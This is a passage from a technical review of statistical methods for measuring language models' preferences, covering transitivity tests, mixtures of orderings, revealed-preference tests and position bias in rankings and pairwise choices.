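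Repeated complete rankings can reveal a cycle too, but only if the model's lists start at different points in the cycle. Suppose it ranks the options ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. A then ranks above B in two thirds of the lists, B above C in two thirds, and C above A in two thirds. A researcher who splits the lists into pairs will see the cycle, while one who fits a Plackett-Luce model will get three equal weights and conclude that the model is indifferent. Even in the best case, the cycle looks weaker in lists than in separate pairs. Each list can agree with at most two of the cycle's three steps, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%, compared with 300% when each pair is asked about separately.

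A model with stable weights can still produce cycles, so cycles are not always evidence against a single ordering. A model that answered at random would produce them in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. With systematic utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 and new Gumbel errors for every question, 21% of triples would form a cycle. With utilities of 6, 3 and 0, 0.4% would. The cycle rate depends on how close the alternatives are as well as on how consistent the model is.

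This makes raw cycle rates hard to interpret. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), language models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. Their judgments violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Gemini-2.5 may have lacked a stable ordering of the answers, or may have had one but applied it with more noise. Distinguishing these explanations requires simulating a consistent but noisy model, as *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) does for choices between films.

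### Weak and strong transitivity

Repeating each question gives $p_{AB}$, the share of runs in which the model picks A over B. Two standard conditions apply when $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least 50%. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires $p_{AC}$ to be at least 50% too, and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least as large as the larger of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong |
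|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 90% | holds | holds |
| 80% | 70% | 65% | holds | fails |
| 80% | 70% | 40% | fails | fails |

The top row shows what the logit predicts. The odds of A over B are 4 to 1 and those of B over C are 7 to 3, so the odds of A over C should be their product, 28 to 3, or about 90%. In the middle row, the order A, B, C still agrees with the majority on every pair, but no set of logit weights can reproduce the percentages. In the bottom row, no order agrees with all three majorities.

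A researcher can also set a stricter standard for the ordering itself. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models judge which of two violated moral principles was worse, with seven principles in all. It defines a single fixed order in two ways. The model's choices must agree with the order on every pair at least half the time under the first definition, and at least 90% of the time under the second. The 90% version tests certainty as well as consistency. A model whose choices follow the logit exactly will fail it whenever two principles matter about equally, because its choices between those two will split almost evenly.

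### The evidence for a single ordering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models have one coherent ordering behind their choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. In most experiments each model answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, and every pair appeared in both orders.

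The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers began with a random selection, fitted utilities to the answers, and then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose members had appeared in few comparisons. Their statistical model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, uses normal errors instead of Gumbel errors:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

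Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average utility, $\sigma$ is the size of its noise, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Unlike the logit, this version allows the size of the noise to differ between outcomes.

The chance of a cycle in a random triple fell sharply as models scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and dropped below 1% for the largest models. In larger models, the fitted utilities also more accurately predicted choices that weren't used in the fit. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that preferences become more coherent as models get larger.

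The low cycle rate rules out decisive but arbitrary choices by large models, since such choices would form cycles in 25% of triples. It is weaker evidence about finer distinctions, because the outcomes include both receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and widely spaced alternatives rarely form cycles. Larger models were also more decisive, and less noise lowers the cycle rate even if the preferences are otherwise unchanged. The accuracy test has a similar limit, because it counts a prediction as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%. A model could pass with the percentages in the middle row of the table above.

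The study supports using one ordering of very different outcomes for the large models of early 2025, such as GPT-4o, but it doesn't establish that one set of preference weights would reproduce how often those models choose each alternative.

Some of a model's answers depend on the order in which the options are listed. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Their main evidence is that averaging over the two orders, which turns such pairs into 50–50 splits, made the utilities fit much better. But a small, constant bias towards A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the answer only when two outcomes are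 close in value. Averaging is appropriate under either explanation, so a transitivity test doesn't have to settle which is right.

### The evidence for several orderings

In September 2026, Chawla and colleagues argued that the inconsistencies in models' choices are more than noise around one ordering. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected the public's judgments about self-driving cars.

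Their test measures how far the choices fall short of strong transitivity. It first orders the items by their average win rate against all the others. For every triple in that order, it then computes

$$\max\left(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\ 0\right)$$

which gives 15 percentage points for the 80–70–65 example and zero when there is no violation. The average over all triples is the observed shortfall. Because a consistent model also produces some shortfall by chance, the researchers built a comparison from the data. They fitted a curve in which an item's chance of winning can only rise with its lead in average win rate, without assuming the logit or any other formula, and simulated 1,000 datasets from that curve with the same number of comparisons per pair. If the observed shortfall is larger than in nearly all the simulations, chance is an unlikely explanation.

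The observed shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. Chawla and colleagues also repeated the test separately within each of the eight combinations of wording and listing order, because each wording might evoke its own consistent ordering and the contradictions might come only from pooling them. The excess shortfall remained in all eight at a significance level of 5% or better, and mostly at 0.1%, the lowest value that 1,000 simulations can give.

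They then fitted a mixture of orderings. In this model, each answer starts with a random draw from up to five sets of utilities. With some probability, the chooser flips a coin; otherwise, it follows the ordinary logit for that set. The results include an "effective" number of orderings, which is 2 when two orderings are equally common and about 1.4 when one accounts for 90% of answers and another for 10%.

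| Model | Excess shortfall, moral dilemmas | Effective orderings | Excess shortfall, city populations | Effective orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 points | 4.89 | 1.7 points | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.7 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 3.03 |
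| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

The excesses in the table are medians over the eight combinations of wording and listing order. They average over all triples, including the many that show no inconsistency, so an excess of 8 or 9 points is substantial.

The best evidence for several orderings comes from a prediction test. Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the missing choices. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat the versions with one ordering. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

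A model can produce several orderings because it is confused about a fact, not because it has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. On the moral dilemmas, different orderings more plausibly reflect different values. Human answers to the dilemmas also split, with 59% fitting an ordering that protects children and pregnant women and 26% fitting one that protects doctors and executives. The single ordering found for Gemma 4 31B resembled the more common human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

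The exact counts are less reliable than the general finding. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, the most it could find, and two of the counts in the table are close to five.

Gemma 4 31B has an effective count of 1.00 in the mixture for the moral dilemmas, although the transitivity test rejected a single ordering for the same choices. The same happened in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Something other than a mixture must explain the shortfall in these cases.

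Unequal noise might explain the inconsistent choices even if a single ordering lies behind them. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices if the noise is independent and identically distributed, so that every item's noise has the same spread. Suppose, however, that offers A and B are precise, with average utilities of 2 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 each, while C is vague about the salary and has an average utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. By the Thurstone formula, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 92%, so it fails even though the average utilities give a single ordering of A, B, C. The Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise differ between items, so the conclusion of Chawla and colleagues doesn't rule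 it out.

The letters labelling the items are another possible cause. In the published algorithm, the researchers draw two random letters for each pair and keep them attached to the same items in every prompt. If a model picks certain letters more often, this would distort each pair's win rate by a fixed amount, and holding the wording and listing order constant wouldn't remove the distortion. But random letters can't help predict pairs left out of the fit, so this objection applies to the transitivity test but not to the gains in prediction.

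If the model does alternate between several orderings, a single set of weights is an average that may describe none of the runs. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for $10,000 of salary and -0.1 for ten minutes of commuting in half of the runs, and 0.2 and -0.7 in the other half. Ten minutes of commuting are then equivalent to $1,250 of salary in the first half and $35,000 in the second. If the pooled weights come out near the averages, 0.5 and -0.4, the analyst will report $8,000.

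Complete rankings can't show cycles, but they make up for this by showing which items move together. Each list comes from one run, so if the model alternates between two orderings, whole groups of items should shift together from list to list. For example, lists that protect children would also tend to sacrifice executives. With independent noise, each item would move on its own. A design that starts a fresh run for every pair can't observe joint movement, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate several orderings from correlated noise. Repeated lists could help separate independent noise from joint movement, with much less computation than asking about all 1,225 pairs.

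### Tests of revealed preference

Economists have an older test of whether a utility function could explain someone's choices, which uses menus instead of pairs. If a model picks X when Y was also available, it has revealed a preference for X over Y. To pass the test, it must not then reveal a strict preference for Y over X, either directly or through a chain of other choices. The economist Hal Varian called this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

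Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested 39 models in October 2024. The models rated five moral statements from 0 to 5, including one on whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 further rounds, the model had to pick one of 100 sets of answers that satisfied a budget. Moving the answer to one statement left less room to move the others, and movement on one of the statements counted double.

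Seror scored each model by how much the budgets have to shrink before all contradictions disappear. A score of 1 means no contradictions. The highest score was only 0.417, for an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. He therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers picking at random from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models beat at least 95% of the simulated choosers, and two, the experimental Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet, beat at least 99%. About two models would pass the 95% test by luck, so the group is more consistent than chance would predict, though any one pass near the threshold could be luck.

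These results show no sign of coherence growing with scale. Llama 3.2 1B passed, while Llama 3.1 405B did worse than 88% of the random choosers. The difficulty of comparing 100 sets of five numbers probably explains much of the difference from *Utility Engineering*. Several models chose the first option in every round. Seror also warns that the scores are probably too low, because a random menu may leave out the answer a consistent model would choose. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no ordering, and passing it shows only that the choices aren't random.

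Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models a much simpler task in June 2026. Each model chose between investments described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and had to answer at once with a single letter. Results were averaged over both listing orders. Whenever one investment had both a higher return and lower risk, all 12 models preferred it. Four models scored a perfect 1.000 on transitivity (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B), seven scored between 0.957 and 0.994, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The score covers only triples whose first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so random choices would score 0.5. Consistency is easier here than on moral dilemmas because the models have only two numbers to weigh for each option.

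The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. When Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was worse than both others, the odds between the original two often changed. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean that the odds changed about fifteenfold. Buchanan and Foster link the low scores to position bias, but decisiveness, meaning how strongly a model reacts to differences between investments, may also contribute. The same proportional change in a preference shifts the odds more in a decisive model, and Gemma 4 31B was the most decisive model and Llama 3.1 8B the least.

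Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' orderings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not. This fits the evidence from pairwise comparisons, where large models rarely form cycles but the percentages still violate strong transitivity. An analyst can be more confident about which of two alternatives a model ranks higher than about how much their weights differ.

### Whether lists and pairs agree

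A model's ranked list and its pairwise choices can each be stable and still disagree, because ranking a list and choosing between pairs are different tasks. In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), a language model ranked 15 test cases against engineering requirements, once in a single list and once by comparing all 105 pairs. The list had a rank correlation of 0.864 with a reference ranking and cost $0.02, while the ranking from pairs had a correlation of 0.854 and cost $0.47.

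This helps anyone who wants a ranking of similar quality with less computation, but it doesn't show that the two methods agree with each other. Two rankings with these correlations to a third could correlate with each other at only 0.48. Questions of preference usually have no reference ranking, so the researcher has to compare the ranking from the list directly with the one from the pairs.

Comparing a model's ranked list with its separate pairwise choices requires a baseline for how often the model gives the same answer when a pair is repeated. In the ranked-choice conjoint study, people also contradicted themselves on repeated pairs. Suppose a model's separate choices match its list on 80% of pairs. If it also gives the same answer to a repeated pair only 80% of the time, noise may explain all of the mismatch. If it gives the same answer 98% of the time, the list and the separate choices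 reflect different orderings, and weights estimated from one do not describe the other.

In simulations for *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), pairs taken from lists produced less accurate rankings than the same number of direct comparisons, but lists produced more accurate rankings for the same money.

When separate pairs form cycles, the researcher has to decide what ranking to report. Karnysheva and colleagues propose giving all members of a cycle the same rank, so the three job offers at the start of this section would tie. This avoids inventing an order, but a single reversed pair can make a long list tie. If ten offers follow a perfect order except that the last beats the first, all ten form one cycle and get the same rank. Ranking them by number of wins would tie only the first with the second and the ninth with the last.

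### Whether lower ranks are as careful as top ranks

The rank-ordered logit also applies the same weights and the same amount of noise to every place on the list. But people may know their favourites well and care little about the order of the rest, or they may get tired.

According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, marketing researchers developed the model independently of economists and called it the exploded logit because it breaks a ranking into a series of choices. Chapman and Staelin (1982) found that the estimated weights can change with the number of ranks analyzed, and proposed testing how many to include. Hausman and Ruud (1987) found that people ranked their top choices more carefully and suggested using only the first few ranks. They gave no general rule for how many, since this depended on the products and the length of the list. Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1992)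 also found that answers at some ranks were more reliable than at others.

The basic test fits the model separately to the top and bottom ranks. With six offers, for example, a researcher can put the first two choices in one group and the remaining three in another. If $\ell_{\text{top}}$ and $\ell_{\text{bottom}}$ are the log-likelihoods of the separate fits and $\ell_{\text{all}}$ is that of one fit to every step, the test statistic is

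$$LR = 2\,(\ell_{\text{top}} + \ell_{\text{bottom}} - \ell_{\text{all}})$$

With two attribute weights, a value above 5.99 rejects equal weights at the 5% level.

How the weights differ matters as much as the rejection. Suppose the top ranks give weights of 0.8 for salary and -0.4 for commuting. If the bottom ranks give 0.4 and -0.2, ten minutes of commuting are worth $5,000 in both sets of ranks, and the lower choices are just twice as noisy. The researcher can keep all the ranks and estimate a separate noise level for each step, an approach that Hausman and Ruud also developed. If the bottom ranks give 0.2 and -0.4 instead, ten minutes are worth $20,000 there, and adjusting for noise cannot reconcile the two sets of weights. Dropping the lower ranks is then safer, though it makes the estimates less precise.

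Respondents may also differ in how far down they can rank. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) built a model in which some people rank the whole list by preference, while others rank only the first few places that way and order the rest at random. The researcher estimates from the data how common each type is, and so doesn't have to cut every ranking off at the same point.

Unequal weights do not prove carelessness, however. In the earlier example of rankings split evenly between A, B, C and C, B, A, offer B never comes first, so its weight at the top rank is the lowest. But B always wins the choice between the remaining two, so its weight at the bottom is the highest. A mixture of orderings can therefore produce unequal weights even when every ranking is made carefully, which means the test can also detect such a mixture from complete rankings alone.

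Comparable tests on language models are hard to find, and the human results don't carry over directly. A model doesn't get bored, but it can lose track of a long list, and in most formats it writes the lowest ranks last. A researcher can separate the effect of low preference from that of late position by requesting the list from best to worst in half of the runs and from worst to best in the other half. If the noise stays with the least preferred offers in both orders, the model probably distinguishes less sharply between them. If it moves to whichever offers come last, it comes from writing the list.

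## How the order of listing changes the ranking

An alternative's place in the prompt can change the rank the model gives it, an effect called *position bias*. Six job offers can be listed in 720 orders, and a model without position bias would rank them the same way every time, apart from noise. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this property permutation invariance and measures departures from it by how much a model's accuracy changes when the passage with the right answer moves within the prompt. Preferences have no right answer, so a researcher has to compare the rankings produced by different orders.

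### Labels and careless respondents

A model may also show *label bias*, favouring a particular label, such as the letter A, wherever it appears. If the first offer in the prompt is always labelled A, label bias looks the same as a bias towards the first position. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), which had models match résumés to jobs, separates the two by shuffling the candidates and their labels independently.

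Someone who only wants preference weights often doesn't need to separate position bias from label bias, but how the letters are assigned matters. Shuffling the offers spreads both biases across all of them if the letters are fixed to positions in the list. If each offer keeps its own letter, a bias toward A follows the same offer through every shuffle and can't be distinguished from a preference for that offer.

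In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put multiple-choice survey questions to models such as GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions. To measure bias towards a choice's position and bias towards its letter, they randomised the order of the choices and the letters separately and collected 3,000 responses per model and question. When the choices stayed in a fixed order, the spread of the answers grew with the logarithm of model size, and the larger models' answers were often as spread out as random picks. A small model's more concentrated answers could easily be mistaken for firmer opinions, but a bias towards the letter A would also concentrate them.

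Surveys of people also have order effects. Some arise when an earlier question influences a later one, which can't happen with a language model if every question gets a fresh run. Others look like position bias but often have a different source. *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences* (Atsusaka and Kim, 2025) deals with respondents who answer arbitrarily, for example by numbering the items from top to bottom. It treats a sample as a mix of careful answers and meaningless ones. A language model's answers need not divide this way, because every run can have the same bias towards the first item.

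### What a fixed order does, and what shuffling leaves behind

Suppose a model likes three offers equally, but being listed first adds 0.7 to an offer's utility. By the logit formula, the first offer comes top with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.7}}{e^{0.7} + 1 + 1} = \frac{2.01}{4.01} = 0.50$$

instead of a third. If every prompt lists A first, the rank-ordered logit will put A's utility 0.7 above the others', however many runs there are. At the salary weight used earlier, 0.8 per $10,000, the top of the list would be worth $8,750 in pay.

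Shuffling the listing order solves this case completely. Each offer is listed first in a third of the runs, so each is ranked first in a third of them, and the estimated weights are equal.

Balancing the order works less well when the offers differ in value. Suppose A's utility is 1 higher than B's, and the first-listed offer gets a bonus of 2. When A is first, it leads by 3 and wins 95% of the time. When B is first, A trails by 1 and wins 27% of the time. Pooling the two orders gives A 61% of the wins, which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.611/0.389)$, or 0.45. This estimate is less than half the true gap, even though each order is used equally often.

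| True gap | A wins when first | A wins when second | Pooled | Gap estimated from pooled wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 94% | 2.74 |

Shuffling is enough for a researcher who only wants to know which of two alternatives ranks higher, because the pooled wins always favour the better offer. But pooling turns the position effect into something like extra noise, which shrinks gaps by different factors and so distorts the weights and ratios such as dollars per minute. In the table, a gap that is really four times as large as another comes out six times as large.

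This matters less when the bonus is smaller. With a bonus of 0.7 instead of 2, the pooled estimate of a gap of 1 would be 0.90, an error many researchers could accept.

### How strong the effect is in recent models

A bonus of 2 is realistic for some small models. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B choose between two ways of running an emergency department. Each option showed an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Each model was asked to answer as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, which made six combinations of model and role.

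For each combination, the researchers presented 24 pairs in both orders and fitted a logit with one term each for waiting time, opening hours and order. They then used it to predict 62 choices on 31 new pairs, and compared the result with that of a simpler model that used only which option came first.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the full choice model and the order-only model both predicted the first option every time, so they were equally accurate, predicting between 85.5% and 90.3% of the new choices correctly. If the options in each pair had been equally attractive, a first-option share of 87% would imply a bonus of 1.9 for being listed first.

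Accuracy is a coarse measure here, so Boresta and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the choice (lower is better). Knowing the waiting times and opening hours clearly improved this score in two of the six cases. It fell from 0.170 to 0.095 for Qwen3.5-27B as a patient, and from 0.213 to 0.142 for the same model as an operations manager. The evidence was inconclusive in the other four cases.

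The fitted weights alone would not have revealed any of this. In the role of a patient, Qwen3.5-9B put 70% of its weight on waiting time and 30% on opening hours, which looks reasonable, but the 95% interval for the waiting-time weight ran from 0% to 100%. Both models are small, and the researchers ran them in compressed form with reasoning turned off, so the result is little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The comparison with an order-only model is still worth repeating on those models.

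The bias can also favour the second item. Besides the pairs of numbers described earlier, Blumer and colleagues tested pairs of given names and pairs of fictional cities. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that ignored the order would pick the first item half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name listed first 82% of the time. GPT-5 Mini picked the name listed first 51% of the time but the city listed first only 39% of the time, so we can't assume that a bias measured on one kind of item applies to another.

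The wording of the request can also change which position is favoured. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favour the first item when given instructions such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards". It leaned more towards the second when given questions with an inserted phrase, such as "in your opinion", at least for names and cities. Only three of the 50 wordings were instructions, so grammar may not be the cause. But the wordings that favoured the first name also tended to favour the first city, which suggests that the differences are more than chance. For Gemini 3 Flash, the variation between wordings was not statistically significant for numbers or names. A study that uses several wordings should balance the listing order within each one, because otherwise an apparent difference between wordings could be a difference in position bias.

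Complete rankings from a stronger model show a much smaller average effect. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank answers from five versions of Llama 3.1 8B to 3,000 questions, each written to test a principle from a publicly drafted list. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of five answers five times, in a new random order each time, producing 15,000 complete rankings. The correlation between an answer's place in the prompt and its final rank was 0.047. An answer in the most favoured place came top 22.4% of the time and one in the least favoured place 17.9%, compared with the 20% expected without bias. With this many rankings, chance would rarely move a share by more than one percentage point, so the bias is real but small. GPT-5.2 was judging other models' answers, and the effect could be different when it is asked to choose between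 options for itself.

### Why a small average bias can hide unstable pairs

The same 15,000 rankings were less stable than the correlation of 0.047 suggests. Two rankings of the same five answers disagreed on about 11% of pairs on average (a mean Kendall's tau of 0.776). Sana and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so reshuffling the answers probably caused much of this disagreement.

Changing the order can reverse many choices even when the average bias is close to zero. One reason is that a small bonus for being listed first only changes the choice between offers that are nearly equal. With a bonus of 0.5, an offer that is exactly as good as its rival is chosen 62% of the time when listed first and 38% when listed second. An offer that is better by 5 is chosen about 99% of the time in either position. If most pairs on a list are far apart in value, they pull the average bias towards zero,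 even though the order still changes the choice in close pairs.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV 1.13, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV judged which response showed more knowledge in 28,040 pairs of survey responses on how interest rates are determined. Swapping the order of the two responses changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs. Randomness explains little of this, because the winner stayed the same 98.6% of the time when the researchers repeated 493 requests unchanged. The average bias was only 0.036 on the probability scale, in favour of the second response.

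| JEV's probability for its choice | Pairs | Winner changes when swapped | Average pull towards the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% | 0.110 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% | 0.072 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% | 0.026 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% | 0.008 |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% | 0.0005 |

Probabilities can fall below 0.50 because JEV could also declare a tie. About 84% of the changes came from the pairs in the top row, which make up a fifth of all pairs. The bottom row contains 44% of the pairs and contributes almost no bias, which makes the overall average look small.

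The other reason is that opposite biases cancel. In a second set of 30,280 pairs, JEV judged which response expressed more uncertainty about a failure to raise the US debt ceiling. The average bias was only 0.003, but swapping the order still changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs. JEV must have favoured the first response in some pairs and the second in others.

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, found a similar balance in six models that compared short texts such as slogans and poems. Li's estimates of the error rate were close whether the better text came first or second. A model with equal error rates doesn't favor either position overall, but it can still change its answer when the texts are swapped. If both rates were 10% and the errors were independent, for example, swapping the texts would produce contradictory answers for 2 × 0.1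 × 0.9, or 18%, of pairs.

A study should therefore report how often swapping the order changes the answer, as well as the average bias. As with comparisons between lists and pairs, the baseline is how often the answer changes when the question is repeated in the same order. In the emergency department study, Qwen3.5-27B, answering as a patient, chose the same option in both orders for only 35% of pairs. Across both models and all roles, repeating a question in the same order gave the same answer 75% to 90% of the time, so noise alone can't explain the 35% agreement.

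Unstable pairs affect a ranking less when it is based on many comparisons. Denney and DiGiuseppe computed scores for all the survey responses twice, once from each order of presentation, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.982. Each response appeared in many comparisons, so the few unstable ones had little effect on its score.

### Random and balanced orders

The simplest remedy is to draw a new random order for every run. With enough runs, this protects the estimated ranking of the alternatives, but the estimated gaps between them still shrink if the position effect is large. With few runs, some alternatives may also be listed first more often than others. If a model ranks six offers six times in random orders, the chance that a particular offer never comes first in the prompt is $(5/6)^6$, or 33%.

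A balanced design removes this element of luck. Rotating the list (ABCDEF, BCDEFA and so on) puts every offer in every place once. But it lists A before B in five of the six orders, which matters if the model tends to favour the earlier of two offers. With four offers, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every offer in every place once and list each offer before each of the others in two of the four orders.

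Randomised orders also make the bias easy to test for. If only the content of the offers matters, the model's first choice should come from each place in the list equally often. Longer patterns, such as "third-listed offer first, first-listed second, second-listed last", should also be equally common. Atsusaka and Kim use a uniformity test of this kind on human rankings. It detects an overall bias, but it can miss opposite biases that cancel, like those in JEV's second set of pairs.

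### A position term in the choice model

Once the orders vary, the researcher can estimate the bonus for each place along with the preference weights. In the rank-ordered logit, this means adding a term to each alternative's systematic utility:

$$V_i = \beta \cdot x_i + \gamma_{\text{place}(i)}$$

One position in the list is the reference, with $\gamma = 0$, so six offers require five extra terms. If the list and its order are fixed, these terms cannot be estimated, because each position always holds the same offer.

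In the earlier example with a gap of 1 and a bonus of 2, the log-odds of A winning are 3 when A is listed first and -1 when it is listed second. Their average is 1, the true gap, and half their difference is 2, the bonus. Averaging the log-odds avoids the shrinkage caused by averaging the percentages. This only works if A wins at least once and loses at least once in each order, because the log-odds are infinite if, for example, A wins every time it is listed first.

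The remedy assumes that the bonus is the same for every alternative and at every step of the ranking. If order favours the first item in some pairs and the second in others, the estimated bonus may be close to zero, and the gaps will shrink almost as much as they would without the bonus term. A study with several wordings should allow a separate bonus for each. Boresta and colleagues warn that even then, subtracting the fitted order effect doesn't necessarily reveal a preference that exists independently of order. The equation describes what the choices would be if the bonus were zero, but every prompt has to present the two options in some order.

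### Averaging over permutations

Another approach is to have the model rank several shuffled versions of the same list and combine the results into one ranking. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) compared this with three alternatives. Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B ranked lists of 15, 25 or 50 films or books for users based on each user's past choices. The researchers derived each ranking from the probabilities the model gave to the items' labels, without random sampling, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking. Any difference between the rankings of a list's 20 shuffled versions therefore had to come from the order.

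They used three measures of consistency:

- Pairwise instability groups places in the prompt into regions, such as the beginning, middle and end. It takes the largest share of rankings in which one item beats another, for any combination of regions, and subtracts the smallest.
- Global inconsistency is the share of pairwise results that contradict the single ranking that fits them best.
- Output consistency is the average Kendall's tau between rankings of the same list.

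The results for lists of 25 items, across the three models and two kinds of item, were as follows:

| Method | Queries per list | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.58–0.70 |
| Average of three shuffled lists | 3 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Pick the best, remove it, reshuffle, repeat | 25 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.06–0.08 | 0.76–0.83 |
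| Correction for measured position bias | up to 10, plus calibration | 0.83–0.89 | 0.33–0.39 | 0.06–0.12 |

Two single answers to differently ordered prompts disagreed on 15% to 21% of item pairs (tau between 0.58 and 0.70). Averaging three lists reduced this disagreement considerably. Having the model pick one item at a time reduced it most, but required 25 times the resources of a single answer.

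The figures for pairwise instability are best used to compare methods. The two items in a pair can each fall in any of three regions of the list, which makes nine combinations, so 20 shuffled lists provide only about two lists per combination. The largest and smallest shares can therefore differ widely by chance, and a value of 0.5 doesn't mean moving an item typically changes its chance of winning by 50 percentage points.

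The method in the last row first measures how the model treats each place in the prompt and then corrects for it. In the film tests with Llama-3.2-3B, an item's chance of reaching the top five depended less on its place in the prompt with this method than in single answers. The method also put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method, for all three models. By the usual standards it reduced position bias and improved the recommendations, but two of its rankings of the same list hardly agreed. An even spread across places doesn't show that rankings are consistent, because ranking at random would also give every place an equal chance of reaching the top five. The method uses only the top item from each of up to ten queries, so the order of most of the 25 items is probably close to arbitrary.

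Averaging the rankings assumes that the shuffles roughly cancel the order bias, but three random orders of 25 items can cancel only part of it. A combined ranking is also less noisy than a single answer, so a rank-ordered logit fitted to combined rankings will produce larger weights for the same preferences. Averaging is suitable for getting one final order, but for estimating preference weights it is better to keep every run separate and include a term for list position.

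Developers can also try to remove the bias from the model itself. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports that models trained on shuffled lists still ranked less well when the relevant passages weren't near the start. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), by Bito and colleagues, changes how the model reads the list so that no item counts as coming before another, and reports almost identical rankings for every order with versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on most commercial models. They also change the model, so the resulting rankings are weaker evidence about the original.

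### Anchor questions

Atsusaka and Kim's remedy for surveys of people uses an *anchor question*, an extra ranking question whose correct order the researcher already knows. In simplified form, it works like this. Suppose a share $p$ of respondents answer carefully and the rest arbitrarily. Because the survey shuffles the items, arbitrary answers to a question with three items spread evenly over the six possible orders, whatever habit produced them. The share of correct answers to the anchor question should then be

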